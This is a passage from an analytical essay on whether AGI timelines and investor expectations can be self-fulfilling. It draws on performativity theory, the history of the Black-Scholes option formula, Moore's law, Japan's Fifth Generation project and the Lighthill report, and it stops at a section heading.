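Investors' calculations are private, but a simple example with invented figures shows what they involve. Suppose an investor in an AI company wants an average return of 20% a year for ten years, and ignores any profits along the way. Her money has to grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19. She imagines one future in which the company builds AGI and makes an annual profit of $100 billion after ten years, and another in which it sells useful software and makes $10 billion. If buyers will then pay 25 times annual profit, the company will be worth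 $2,500 billion in the first future and $250 billion in the second. Dividing by 6.19 gives the price she should pay for the company today, which is about $404 billion if she were sure of the first future and $40 billion if she were sure of the second.

Let *p* be the probability of the AGI future. A price of $300 billion is then just acceptable when

404*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 300,

which gives a *p* of about 0.71. She should invest if she thinks the AGI future is more than 71% likely.

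The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a profit she had to imagine, since nobody has seen the accounts of a company with AGI. If she imagines an annual profit of $300 billion instead of $100 billion, the required probability falls from 71% to about 22%. She also has to decide how likely the AGI future is, with no record of similar cases to go by. Two investors can use the same spreadsheet and disagree completely because they entered different assumptions about the future.

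*Deep Hype* cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI, for their own purposes, as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. AGI is bound to be profitable under that definition, but the definition does not help an investor judge whether OpenAI will ever earn that much.

The aim stated in the funding round's announcement does not prove that the investors were counting on AGI. The documents in which they justified the investment to their own partners would be better evidence.

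### Promises that are hard to disprove

In *Deep Hype*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves extends Beckert's theory to AGI. The paper examines blog posts, interviews, Senate testimony and other statements and documents from prominent people and companies in the field, and sorts them into nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI means, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics.

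"Deep hype" is the paper's term for promises to transform civilisation that are so distant and vague that people can hardly verify them now. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but a disappointing product can't refute the promise that AGI will help people colonise the galaxy. Vagueness also lets promoters switch to another use if the first one fails, which would be harder for a company that had promised only a better insulin.

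The paper is theoretical and does not explain how Belsunces Gonçalves chose the statements, so readers cannot tell how typical they are. It also dates an open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, but the letter appeared in March. More seriously, the paper first reports a controversy over whether AGI is feasible and later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". This assumes the sceptics are right and abandons the useful part of Beckert's definition, under which a fictional expectation may come true.

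The claim about verification holds for the most ambitious promises and for some that come with dates. The paper quotes Dario Amodei as saying powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or much later, which almost no outcome could contradict. But many nearer milestones are easy to check. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters had been predicting when this would happen for years, and many had expected it to take longer.

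Success at mathematics gives investors some reason to take people who make promises about the galaxy more seriously, though it does not verify those promises. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. Some of that credibility is deserved, because investors would have had good reason to doubt the distant forecasts if the nearer ones had kept failing.

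### Do AI investors have enough to calculate with?

Beckert's examples include the dot-com boom and the enthusiasm for biotechnology in the late 1990s. Today's AI investors seem to have more evidence than many of the people who bought those shares, because they have scaling laws and AI companies have growing revenue that analysts can project. Beckert says that the concept of fictional expectations does not apply where people can know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. His theory therefore explains less about an AI investment when people can calculate more of it.

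This is a good objection to his stronger statements. *Imagined futures*, the 2013 article, says in a footnote that mocking point forecasts for being wrong would be a mistake, because they are "necessarily wrong". But a forecast that nobody could have calculated may still turn out to be right. Engineers who predict a model's error from smaller training runs are also doing a real calculation, which they can compare with the result a few months later.

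However, investors want profit, and lower error leads to profit only if the model gains abilities that customers want, customers pay more for those abilities than they cost to provide, and the money goes to the company they funded rather than its rivals. Scaling laws do not predict any of these outcomes. An investor may have good reasons to expect all three, but she is still imagining them in Beckert's sense.

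Reliable scaling laws could make profit harder to predict. If one company can work out what it would gain from a larger model, its rivals can do the same and build one too. Knight argued that profit depends on outcomes nobody can calculate, because competition tends to remove any gain that everyone can foresee. An investor hoping for exceptional returns therefore needs something beyond predictable scaling, such as a belief that one company will reach AGI well before the others.

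Revenue is a bigger problem for the theory. A lender who expects repayment within two years from signed customer contracts relies very little on an imagined future, while a shareholder who pays for profits in the 2030s relies on one much more. An analyst could estimate how much more by valuing the existing business at the growth rates of mature software companies and treating the rest of the share price as payment for that future. The estimate would depend heavily on the growth rate chosen, but its trend would still be informative. If revenue rose much faster than the share price, expectations of AGI would account for less of the price than before, even if executives talked about AGI just as often.

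## When does a model change the world to fit itself?

An investor valuing an AI company has to imagine its future profits, but she discounts them with a formula she probably learned from economists. Sociologists of finance study how such formulas affect the markets where people use them. In one well-documented case, prices moved towards a formula's predictions after traders started using it.

The French sociologist Michel Callon claimed in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" broadly, to cover practices such as accounting and marketing as well as academic research. He argued that markets need equipment, and that economic ideas are part of it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives the example of wheat in nineteenth-century Chicago. Growers had shipped it in sacks that they owned until the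 final sale. To trade contracts for unharvested wheat, merchants needed one lot to be as good as another, so warehouses mixed different growers' wheat in giant bins and inspectors graded it. On Callon's view, a theory of prices can be part of a market's equipment, just as the bins and grades were.

The British sociologist Barry Barnes argued in 1983 that people's shared beliefs sustain many social facts. A metal disc is money if people collectively treat it as money, and someone is a leader if followers regard her as one. None of these beliefs has to be mistaken. Barnes described society as a whole as a "monumental, sublime, self-fulfilling prophecy". The sociologist Kieran Healy connects this argument with an earlier criticism of Merton by Daya Krishna, who pointed out that a bank's survival also depends on its depositors' belief that it is sound.

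### MacKenzie's levels

MacKenzie named the strongest of his three levels of performativity after Barnes. Counterperformativity is its opposite.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Traders, regulators or other people in the economy use the model | Documents, procedures or software that show the use |
| Effective | Their use of the model makes a difference | A comparison with what would have happened without it |
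| Barnesian | Their use of the model makes the world more like the model | A better fit after people adopt it, and grounds for ruling out other causes |
| Counterperformativity | Their use of the model makes the world less like the model | A worse fit after people adopt it, and grounds for thinking that the use caused it |

The generic level is the easiest to establish, but it proves little. The United States government used game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, in its radio spectrum auctions. The critics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah suggest, in effect, that the auctions would have had much the same results without it. If so, game theory was performative in these auctions only in the generic sense.

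A better fit is not conclusive either, because prices might have moved towards the model for another reason. MacKenzie accepts that certainty is usually impossible and treats whether the model caused the change as an ordinary question of historical causation.

Biggs regards Barnesian performativity as Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy under a new name. The two are close, but MacKenzie prefers his own term partly because "prophecy" suggests something in people's heads. A model built into a bank's software can affect trades by employees who distrust the model or have never heard of it. MacKenzie also wants to avoid Merton's implication that the belief began as an error. The concepts differ in another way that matters for forecasts with dates, since a model can become more accurate and still be wrong, while a prophecy either comes true or fails.

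### The option formula

The main evidence for the Barnesian level comes from options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. Someone with an option to buy a share for $100 will use it if the share is worth $110 and let it lapse if the share is worth $90.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, showed that under certain assumptions the value of this right does not depend on how likely the share is to rise. Suppose, for example, that a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 next month, and that borrowing is free. The option will then pay either $10 or nothing. An investor can get the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5 of her own and buying half a share. If the share rises, her half is worth $55, which leaves $10 after she repays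 the loan. If it falls, her half is worth $45, and she has nothing left after repaying the loan.

She has copied the option for $5, so the option should cost $5 too, however likely the share is to rise. If options sold for $8, she could sell one, spend $5 on the copy and keep $3 at no risk. Economists call the copy a replicating portfolio and the riskless trade arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices.

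Real share prices change continually, so the investor would have to keep adjusting her copy. Black and Scholes assumed that the share price follows a log-normal random walk. This means that its percentage changes are random and follow something close to a bell curve, which makes sudden huge moves almost impossible. They also assumed that trading costs nothing, that people can borrow freely at the riskless rate of interest, and that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty. For a share that pays no dividend, and an option usable only on its final day, the formula is

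C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the price of the option, S the price of the share, K the strike price, r the risk-free interest rate and T the time in years until the option expires. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and σ is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves. If the share price and the strike price are both $100, the interest rate is 5% and the option expires in a year, the formula gives $10.45 for a volatility of 20% and $14.23 for a volatility of 30%.

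Nobody can observe volatility directly, which makes the formula hard to test. But the formula can be used backwards to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price. If the model is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike prices, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

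### How prices came to fit

At first, the Black-Scholes formula fit option prices only approximately. Black and Scholes tested it on the small, informal options market in New York, using the diaries of a broker who had recorded his customers' contracts. They found that sellers generally got better prices than the formula allowed (MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and its Worlds*).

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, and Black and Scholes published their main article the following month, according to a piece reposted by Today in the Markets. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that prices in Chicago initially differed from the formula's prices even more than New York prices did. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a blog post based on MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's history of the exchange, quotes an estimate that call options were at first "maybe 30-40 percent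 overvalued".

MacKenzie reports that the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s. Athenarium, drawing on the same history, gives a deviation of less than 1% for options on share indexes by 1986.

Black had meanwhile started selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders could consult on the exchange floor. Healy mentions that colleagues sometimes mocked traders who used the sheets, saying they weren't man enough to manage without them. Traders used the sheets for "spreading". If two options on the same share expire on the same date, but one's price implies a volatility of 25% and the other's implies 35%, then according to the model the first is cheap relative to the second. A trader buys the first and sells the second, which raises the first price and lowers the second, so the implied volatilities move closer together.

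The economist Mark Rubinstein later carried out the most thorough early tests of the formula, which in essence checked whether the line was flat. Spreaders had been making money from departures from that line, and removing them in the process, so they probably helped the model pass its most important test. Healy, who is sceptical of much else in the book, accepts this as MacKenzie's best example of Barnesian performativity. The traders already wanted to make money before they had the formula, and they used the sheets to find where they could, so they did not have to adopt an economist's view of human nature.

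The formula also helped make some of its own assumptions more realistic. It assumed easy borrowing and no commissions, but in 1973 commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule known as Regulation T prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later used the model to exempt options market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell options, as long as they held roughly the number of shares needed, according to the theory, to offset their risk.

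Options had also long been seen as gambling, and several American states had once banned them. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that the formula had changed this: "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options." Rissman was not impartial and was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but his account is plausible, because officials would have found it easier to approve a market whose prices had a published mathematical justification.

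In the same years, computers and communications also became much faster, brokers lost their fixed commissions, and free-market economists gained influence over policy. Mixon (2009) compared how options were priced before and after 1973 and found that not every aspect of pricing changed as sharply as the volume of trading. He concludes that the new exchanges directly caused the growth in trading, while the model refined methods that traders were already using and played "a key supporting role". *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model (2023)* likewise argues that the model could shape the market only under conditions that outside factors had created.

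This evidence weakens the claim that the formula created the modern options market more than it weakens the narrower claim about prices. Competition between traders on a busy exchange would probably have made overpriced options cheaper anyway, but it explains less well why the prices of options with different strike prices came to match one particular formula.

### The 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987, the American stock market had its largest one-day fall. The price of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, which are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, fell by 29%. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein, whom MacKenzie cites, calculated that the probability of such a fall would have been about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if prices followed a log-normal random walk.

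Option prices have fitted the original formula less well since the 1987 crash. The flat line it predicts has become a slope, known as the volatility skew, and options that protect against a steep fall cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie thinks crashes are too rare to fully explain the size of the skew. The 1987 crash nearly set off a chain of bankruptcies among market makers, and he tentatively suggests that the higher prices are a collective defence against another one.

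The use of option theory may also have contributed to the crash. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", which followed a rule, derived from the theory, of selling as the market fell. Like the option formula, the rule assumed that investors could trade without affecting prices. That was reasonable for one investor, but when many followed the rule on the same day, their selling probably pushed prices down further and triggered more selling. If so, using the theory made one of its assumptions false. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance mattered, since share prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used it.

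MacKenzie and Bamford (2018), writing in New Left Review, argue that a model is counterperformative only if people's use of it undermines what it assumes, so a failed prediction alone is not enough. The undermining can be deliberate, since users can foresee a model's effects and may adopt it to prevent the outcome it describes. For example, a regulator might make banks use a model that predicts many loan defaults. The banks then lend more cautiously, and fewer borrowers default than the model predicted, as the regulator had hoped.

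### Was the formula simply right?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that Black and Scholes's theory of option pricing succeeded because markets changed and traders used the theory in arbitrage. In their view, Black and Scholes had not discovered a pattern already present in prices, or a correct pricing method that traders then gradually learned.

MacKenzie nevertheless argues that not just any formula would have worked as well, even if important enough people had proposed it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebraic slip and published a formula that gave double the right value. In the simplified case above, it would have priced the option at $10. Anyone who noticed could have sold options for $10, reproduced their payoffs for $5 and kept the difference, until the buyers ran out of money or gave up the formula.

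Healy thinks this concession deserves more weight than the rest of the book gives it. He argues that traders kept using the formula because it worked, and that it worked because it was a real discovery about the rules of their market. He compares it to a winning trick discovered in a familiar game, which players can't ignore once they know it. This seems a fair correction, and it is compatible with Barnesian performativity. Arbitrage ruled out most formulas, but the use of one that survived still changed prices.

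MacKenzie argues that if traders had only been learning the correct prices, the formula's fit should not have got worse after the 1987 crash. A sceptic can answer that they were still learning, and that the crash taught them something the formula had left out. But that would mean prices had closely matched, for about ten years, a formula that was badly wrong about the risk of a crash. The accuracy of its assumption about share prices cannot explain that match, so the traders' use of the formula becomes a more likely explanation.

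Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same event, arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the underlying theory. He is right about the assumption that share prices are log-normal, which MacKenzie agrees did not become truer. They disagree largely about which part of the model has to come true. A formula can directly influence option prices, because these are what traders agree to pay, but the traders who use it have much less control over how far the whole stock market can fall in a day.

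### Disputes about the words

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the term "performativity" in *Performativity* (2013). For Austin, saying the words of a christening or a bet is itself the act. Mäki points out that publishing an option formula does not create option prices in this way. People have to learn the formula, calculate with it, persuade their employers and trade, and each step causes the next. He adds that, by MacKenzie's definitions, physics "performs" bridges, because engineers use physics and build different bridges as a result.

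The comparison with bridges is a good objection to the generic and effective levels, which are very broad, but not to the Barnesian level, because building a bridge doesn't make physics more accurate. MacKenzie originally called that level "Austinian", and explains in *Is Economics Performative?* (2006) that he changed the name in case readers thought performativity was purely linguistic. Mäki replies that the definition stayed the same. He leaves aside the evidence about markets, so if he is right, MacKenzie can keep his findings but needs a different word.

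The new name is still somewhat confusing, though, because Barnes's own examples involve no chain of causes. When an absolute monarch declares Robin Hood an outlaw, the declaration itself makes him one. Similarly, if a contract said that AGI has arrived when a named panel declares it, the panel's declaration would create AGI for the purposes of the contract without giving the machine any new abilities.

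The management scholar Teppo Felin makes a more serious criticism, which Foss (2006) quotes with approval in *Pomo Periscope VI*, though Foss had not yet read the book. Felin says that theories of performativity set no limits on what people can make true by asserting it. He also calls counterperformativity "suspiciously convenient for retrospective story-telling", because it can label any failed prediction. No outcome could count against a theory that treats every success as performativity and every failure as counterperformativity.

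MacKenzie denies that just any formula could have succeeded, which answers the complaint about limits. The complaint about labels is harder to dismiss. His definitions require evidence that people's use of a model caused reality to depart from it, so not every failed prediction qualifies. But scholars usually apply the label after the event, when it is easy to find a mechanism that fits. They would answer Felin better by saying in advance which of a model's assumptions its users are likely to undermine, and how.

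### What an AGI timeline would have to do

A timeline is performative in the generic sense once people use it to make decisions. An investment committee might enter 2032 in a valuation as the year AGI arrives, or a ministry might plan a research programme around that date. Minutes and spreadsheets would be good evidence of such use, but a speech that mentions the date would not show that anyone had relied on it.

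A timeline is effectively performative only if the committee decides differently than it would have with another timeline or none. As suggested earlier, if companies cancelled data centres when confidence in AGI fell but sales held up, that would be evidence of effective performativity.

At the Barnesian level, people's use of the timeline would have to bring the arrival of AGI closer to the forecast date. Suppose an influential forecast says 2030, and AGI would have arrived in 2040 without it. The forecast attracts investment that brings AGI forward to 2034. This is closer to the forecast date, but the forecast was still wrong, so it did not fulfil itself. If the forecast instead alarmed governments into restrictions that delayed AGI until 2045, it would have been counterperformative. A forecast of 2040 that would otherwise have been right would also be counterperformative if it attracted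 so much investment that AGI arrived in 2033.

The Barnesian level is much harder to demonstrate for an AGI timeline than for the option formula, because nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without the forecast. Traders used the formula repeatedly, and whenever a price strayed from it, somebody could profit by pushing the price back. No similar trade can push the arrival of AGI towards 2030. Rubinstein also had records of many trades to analyse, while an AGI timeline offers no such series. A scaling law resembles the option formula more closely in that engineers can consult it whenever they plan a large training run.

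Researchers can study a timeline's assumptions without waiting for AGI. Many timelines assume that companies will keep spending more on compute. If investors read such a timeline and provide the money, they make that assumption truer, much as regulators made an assumption of options pricing truer when they relaxed the borrowing rules for options traders. The timeline will also assume that AGI requires a certain amount of compute, and that assumption could remain as wrong as the log-normal random walk was in 1987.

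## What do earlier technology forecasts show?

Moore's law is the best-known candidate for a self-fulfilling technology forecast, because chipmakers planned around it for decades while it roughly held true. The case is hard to interpret because people kept changing the forecast, and because there were good technical reasons to expect chips to improve whatever anyone predicted.

### Moore's two forecasts

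In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that by 1975 it might make economic sense to put 65,000 components on a single chip. Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64, so he was predicting ten doublings in ten years. He had five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

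Moore's reasoning was about cost. Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But adding components also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip, so beyond some number the cost per component starts to rise again. Tuomi reports in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore put this number at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore expected better manufacturing to keep raising it.

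He checked the forecast in 1975, after co-founding Intel. His newest example was a memory chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD), which Intel was preparing to release. It had about 32,000 components, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. That is nine doublings instead of ten, a very small miss for an extrapolation from five data points. But the choice of chip made the forecast look better. Intel soon withdrew the CCD, and its 8080 processor from the same period had only 4,500 transistors.

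Moore also revised the rate. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer printing had fitted about 32 times as many components into a given space. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, and he attributed the remaining hundredfold to cleverness, such as using up the empty space between components. CCD memories had almost no empty space left, so he expected gains from cleverness to end and the number of components to double only every two years by the end of the decade. In fact CCD memories failed because background radiation caused errors in them, and growth slowed almost immediately to about the rate he had predicted.

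Moore's forecast is very unlikely to have been self-fulfilling in its first decade. He later recalled that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it in 1975. Something close to the yearly doubling he predicted had happened anyway, so engineers and customers produced exponential growth before the industry was using the forecast as a guide.

### How the forecast became a target

In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, published Moore's graph in two widely read magazines. Moore had plotted only the most complex chips and left out 1965 to 1968 because few products in those years came near the limit of what factories could make. Noyce's articles dropped these qualifications, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.

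Competition was changing at the same time. Chipmakers increasingly depended on sales of DRAM, the memory chips used in almost every computer. Buyers could easily switch from one company's DRAM to another's, so they chose mainly on price. The cost of making a chip fell quickly as production grew, so the first company to sell a new generation could cut its prices early. A company that arrived late had to match those prices while its own costs were still high.

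Five Japanese companies had prepared for the DRAM market in a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979, with the government paying about 40% of the cost. For the 64-kilobit generation, most American companies tried to introduce methods they would need for the next generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. In the 1960s the delays would probably have held up the whole generation, because nobody else could have supplied the chips. This time the late companies lost customers, and by 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market.

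Companies could therefore lose money by being too ambitious as well as by being slow, and the pace became steadier. The density of DRAM chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s doubled about every 26 months. Before then, "Moore's law" had been a series of different laws, each lasting a few years. Foreign competition helped one of them last, and by the mid-1980s people in the industry commonly equated its pace with Moore's law.

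This history doesn't show that belief in Moore's law kept the pace steady, because a company afraid of Hitachi would have hurried even without the law. But designing a new memory chip takes years, and a company could use the law to estimate how far Hitachi would have advanced by the time its own chip was ready.

Suppliers needed such an estimate too. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that changing one step in chipmaking usually requires changing the steps before and after it, and that different firms make the tools and materials for each. A maker of printing equipment has to start work long before any chipmaker orders the machine, and its lenses and the chemicals that go with them can only be used together. These firms cannot see all of one another's plans, but a shared date lets them prepare for the same generation of chips. Executives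 find it hard to depart from that date because they expect everyone else to keep to it.

Building a chip factory also became a bigger financial risk. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, puts the cost of a new factory at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, both in 1995 dollars. A company would not spend the larger sum unless it was fairly confident that the equipment and the customers would be there.

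In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, put the shared dates in a roadmap that ran to 2010. Schaller quotes its statement that Moore's law was a "central assumption". In 1996 Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He pointed to the roadmap, which continued the industry's habit of starting a new generation every three years, and said companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up that pace. The physicist and chip designer Carver Mead thought Moore had given engineers "permission to believe" that progress would continue, after which some of them did the calculations and found that it could. This closely resembles the promise-requirement cycle, except that the whole industry took on the requirement together.

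Mody compares Moore's law to the laws of economics. Supply and demand depend partly on physical facts, such as how scarce copper is, and partly on what large numbers of people choose to do, and a central bank can influence them with an announcement. The comparison works well for showing that Moore's law depends on both physical limits and collective behaviour. It works less well for explaining self-fulfilment, because supply and demand affect even people who have never heard of them, while Moore's law can fulfil itself only through people who use it to plan.

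The roadmap's dates also proved wrong. In the later 1990s, chipmakers moved to a new generation about every two years instead of every three. The roadmap may have encouraged this, because companies could see when their rivals planned to reach each generation and try to get there first. If so, the roadmap greatly influenced the industry and made its own dates less accurate.

### Was there ever a law?

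Tuomi argues that Moore's law never described the industry accurately and did not drive it. He first objects that people restated the law whenever it stopped fitting. In 1965 it concerned the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip, and in 1975 the number on the most complex. Later versions concerned processing power, and then the price of computing. The most popular version has a doubling every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving for transistors. Even Schaller's careful history wrongly attributes that figure to the 1975 revision.

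Tuomi then compares the law with the number of transistors on Intel's processors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Under the 18-month version of the law, it would have grown from 2,250 on Intel's first processor in 1971 to more than 1.4 billion by 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

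Moore's own two-year version fits the same data much better. It predicts about 52 million transistors for 2000, and the average doubling time over the 29 years was between 24 and 25 months. Tuomi could fairly reply that growth was very uneven between the two dates, since the Pentium II of 1997 had fewer than half the transistors that the two-year rule predicts. Also, most of the Pentium 4's transistors were memory that earlier computers had kept on separate chips. Still, the forecast was only about a quarter too high after nearly 19,000-fold growth, so "never valid" is too harsh.

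His evidence on what drove the industry is stronger. Chipmakers repeatedly ran short of profitable uses for more complex chips, until new products such as the calculator, the personal computer and the internet created demand. In the mid-1980s they built far more capacity than customers wanted, and prices collapsed. Intel had designed its next memory chip, but mass-producing it would have required $400 million of new facilities with no obvious prospect of profit. The company left the DRAM business, even though its managers, including Moore himself, knew Moore's law as well as anyone.

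However, Tuomi also describes an industry that kept "falling forward" in the hope that the law would hold. In the early 1960s Noyce had promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to drop. This later became normal practice among chipmakers. Low prices attracted buyers, and selling more chips helped bring the cost down. So expectations did influence the industry, although this kind of pricing began before Moore's article was published.

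### What physics allowed

Doubling the number of components in a given area means shrinking each one to about 71% of its former length and width, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about half. A chip has enormous numbers of nearly identical parts, so engineers who can shrink one can usually shrink them all, and then shrink them again. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to make transistors smaller without producing more heat per unit of area. For about thirty years, smaller transistors cost less, ran faster and used less power.

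Few technologies are like this. A car that gets 25 miles per gallon would reach 1,600 after six doublings. Even if carmakers published a roadmap with those figures and their suppliers believed it, nobody knows how to build such a car.

Processor speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the first IBM personal computer of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, and Intel spoke publicly of reaching 10 gigahertz. Then transistors became so small that current leaked through them when they were meant to be off. Dennard's method stopped working, and speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz because faster chips overheated. The same companies, with the same customers and much the same faith in progress, kept increasing the number of transistors per chip, but heat prevented them from raising speeds at the earlier rate.

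This limits what belief in Moore's law can explain, but it doesn't show that the belief had no effect. If the law was only a description, companies would have released each generation when it was ready, and people would have adjusted the law afterwards. If it was a target, companies that were falling behind would have spent extra money to catch up. The best evidence would be a company's internal schedules, showing how long engineers thought a generation would take, when it was due under the law, and what managers spent to close the gap.

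Nobody seems to have assembled such records across the industry. The roadmap's stated assumption and the testimony of Moore and Mead are good evidence that people used the law in planning. Motorola and Texas Instruments also redesigned their chips at enormous cost to keep up in the 64-kilobit generation, which fits the view that the law was a target, but Japanese competition explains it just as well. The pace of DRAM had become steady more than ten years before the 1994 roadmap, so the roadmap cannot have steadied it. Tuomi shows that the popular law was a poor description, but companies could still have aimed for it and missed.

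Companies would probably have kept shrinking transistors without a shared forecast, because it was possible and profitable and they were competing with each other. The forecast probably kept the shrinking closer to schedule, and perhaps made it somewhat faster, by getting suppliers ready at the same time. That would be a limited form of Barnesian performativity. A forecast of AI progress could have a similar effect on the pace of work if the path it assumes is technically feasible.

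### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The ministry had also backed the successful memory-chip programme. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The new machines were supposed to reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Early plans included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

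The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, if the programmer enters the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, the computer can infer that Hana is Yumi's grandmother. The project planned to build special hardware with many processors that could draw such inferences at once.

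The forecast drew large investments in Japan and abroad. Japan spent a little over 50 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on the project, which alarmed foreign governments. In 1983, Britain started the Alvey programme, with about £350 million of public and industrial money, and the American defence research agency began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Both governments had other reasons for starting these programmes, but fear of Japan helped the programmes' supporters win the argument.

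By 1992 the project had built working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had trained many young researchers. It hadn't produced computers that could converse or translate, as the early plans had suggested it would, and few companies wanted what it had built. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. Fuchi complained that outsiders had exaggerated the original aims. He had some grounds for this, since the project had narrowed its goals early on, but foreign governments had been alarmed by the grand version.

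The Fifth Generation project probably didn't fail for lack of money or belief. The same ministry had supported several of the same companies in the memory-chip programme, and both efforts cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In memory chips the companies were catching up along a path American firms had already shown to exist, whereas nobody knew whether fast logical inference would lead to machines that could converse, and it didn't. The project also failed partly because ordinary processors, improving rapidly in line with Moore's law, overtook much of its special hardware.

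Computers that converse and translate well arrived about thirty years after the Fifth Generation project ended. Engineers built them by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, with very little help from logic programming. The project's planners were right that such machines were possible, but they funded the wrong method, and a larger budget for it would probably not have produced the machines they wanted.

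### The Lighthill report

A decade earlier, Britain had acted on a forecast of the opposite kind. The Science Research Council, which funded most of the country's academic AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He finished his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with replies from researchers.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of automation for specific industrial or scientific purposes and of using computers to study the brain. The third part, the attempt to build general-purpose robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he found it mostly disappointing. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 30 options at each step has 900 sequences to examine after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten, so a method that succeeds on a toy problem can be hopeless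 on a real one. He expected the two useful parts to join neighbouring fields over the next 25 years and AI to break up as a single subject.

The council then reduced its support, and AI research continued on a substantial scale at only a few British universities. Lighthill's pessimism may have been self-fulfilling, since researchers without grants seldom make breakthroughs, but the council may have wanted to make cuts anyway. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council gave Lighthill some initial direction, so his report was less independent than it looked. Researchers at Edinburgh, the leading British centre, had also been quarrelling with each other, which made the field harder to defend.

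American experience helps to show which of Lighthill's two predictions may have been self-fulfilling. The United States had much larger AI laboratories. Its defence research agency also cut AI funding in the mid-1970s, but it had its own reasons, including pressure from Congress to fund only work with a military use. American researchers still had more money than the British, and they didn't build general-purpose robots in the next ten years either. Lighthill's technical pessimism would therefore probably have proved right for that period even without any cuts. His prediction that AI would break up as a subject is more likely to have been self-fulfilling, because a subject needs jobs and students to survive and the council could take those away.

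Sceptical forecasts can fulfil themselves more easily than optimistic ones, because they can come true for lack of money alone, while an optimistic forecast needs both money and a method that works. A sceptical forecast is also harder to prove wrong, because nobody can point to the discoveries that unfunded researchers would have made. But it holds everywhere only if other funders stay away too. Lighthill's forecast held in Britain for about ten years, until the Alvey programme began funding AI research again under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government had set up Alvey largely in response to Japan's overoptimistic forecast.

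## Under what conditions can a forecast confirm itself?

Chipmakers read the 1994 roadmap and then moved faster than its dates. Forecasters who knew exactly how companies would react could have looked for dates that would still be right after the companies had read them. Such dates do not always exist, but in the 1950s three scholars worked out a condition under which they do.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the mathematics of such effects, describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on forecasts of prices and the other by Herbert Simon on forecasts of elections.

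### Forecasts that survive publication

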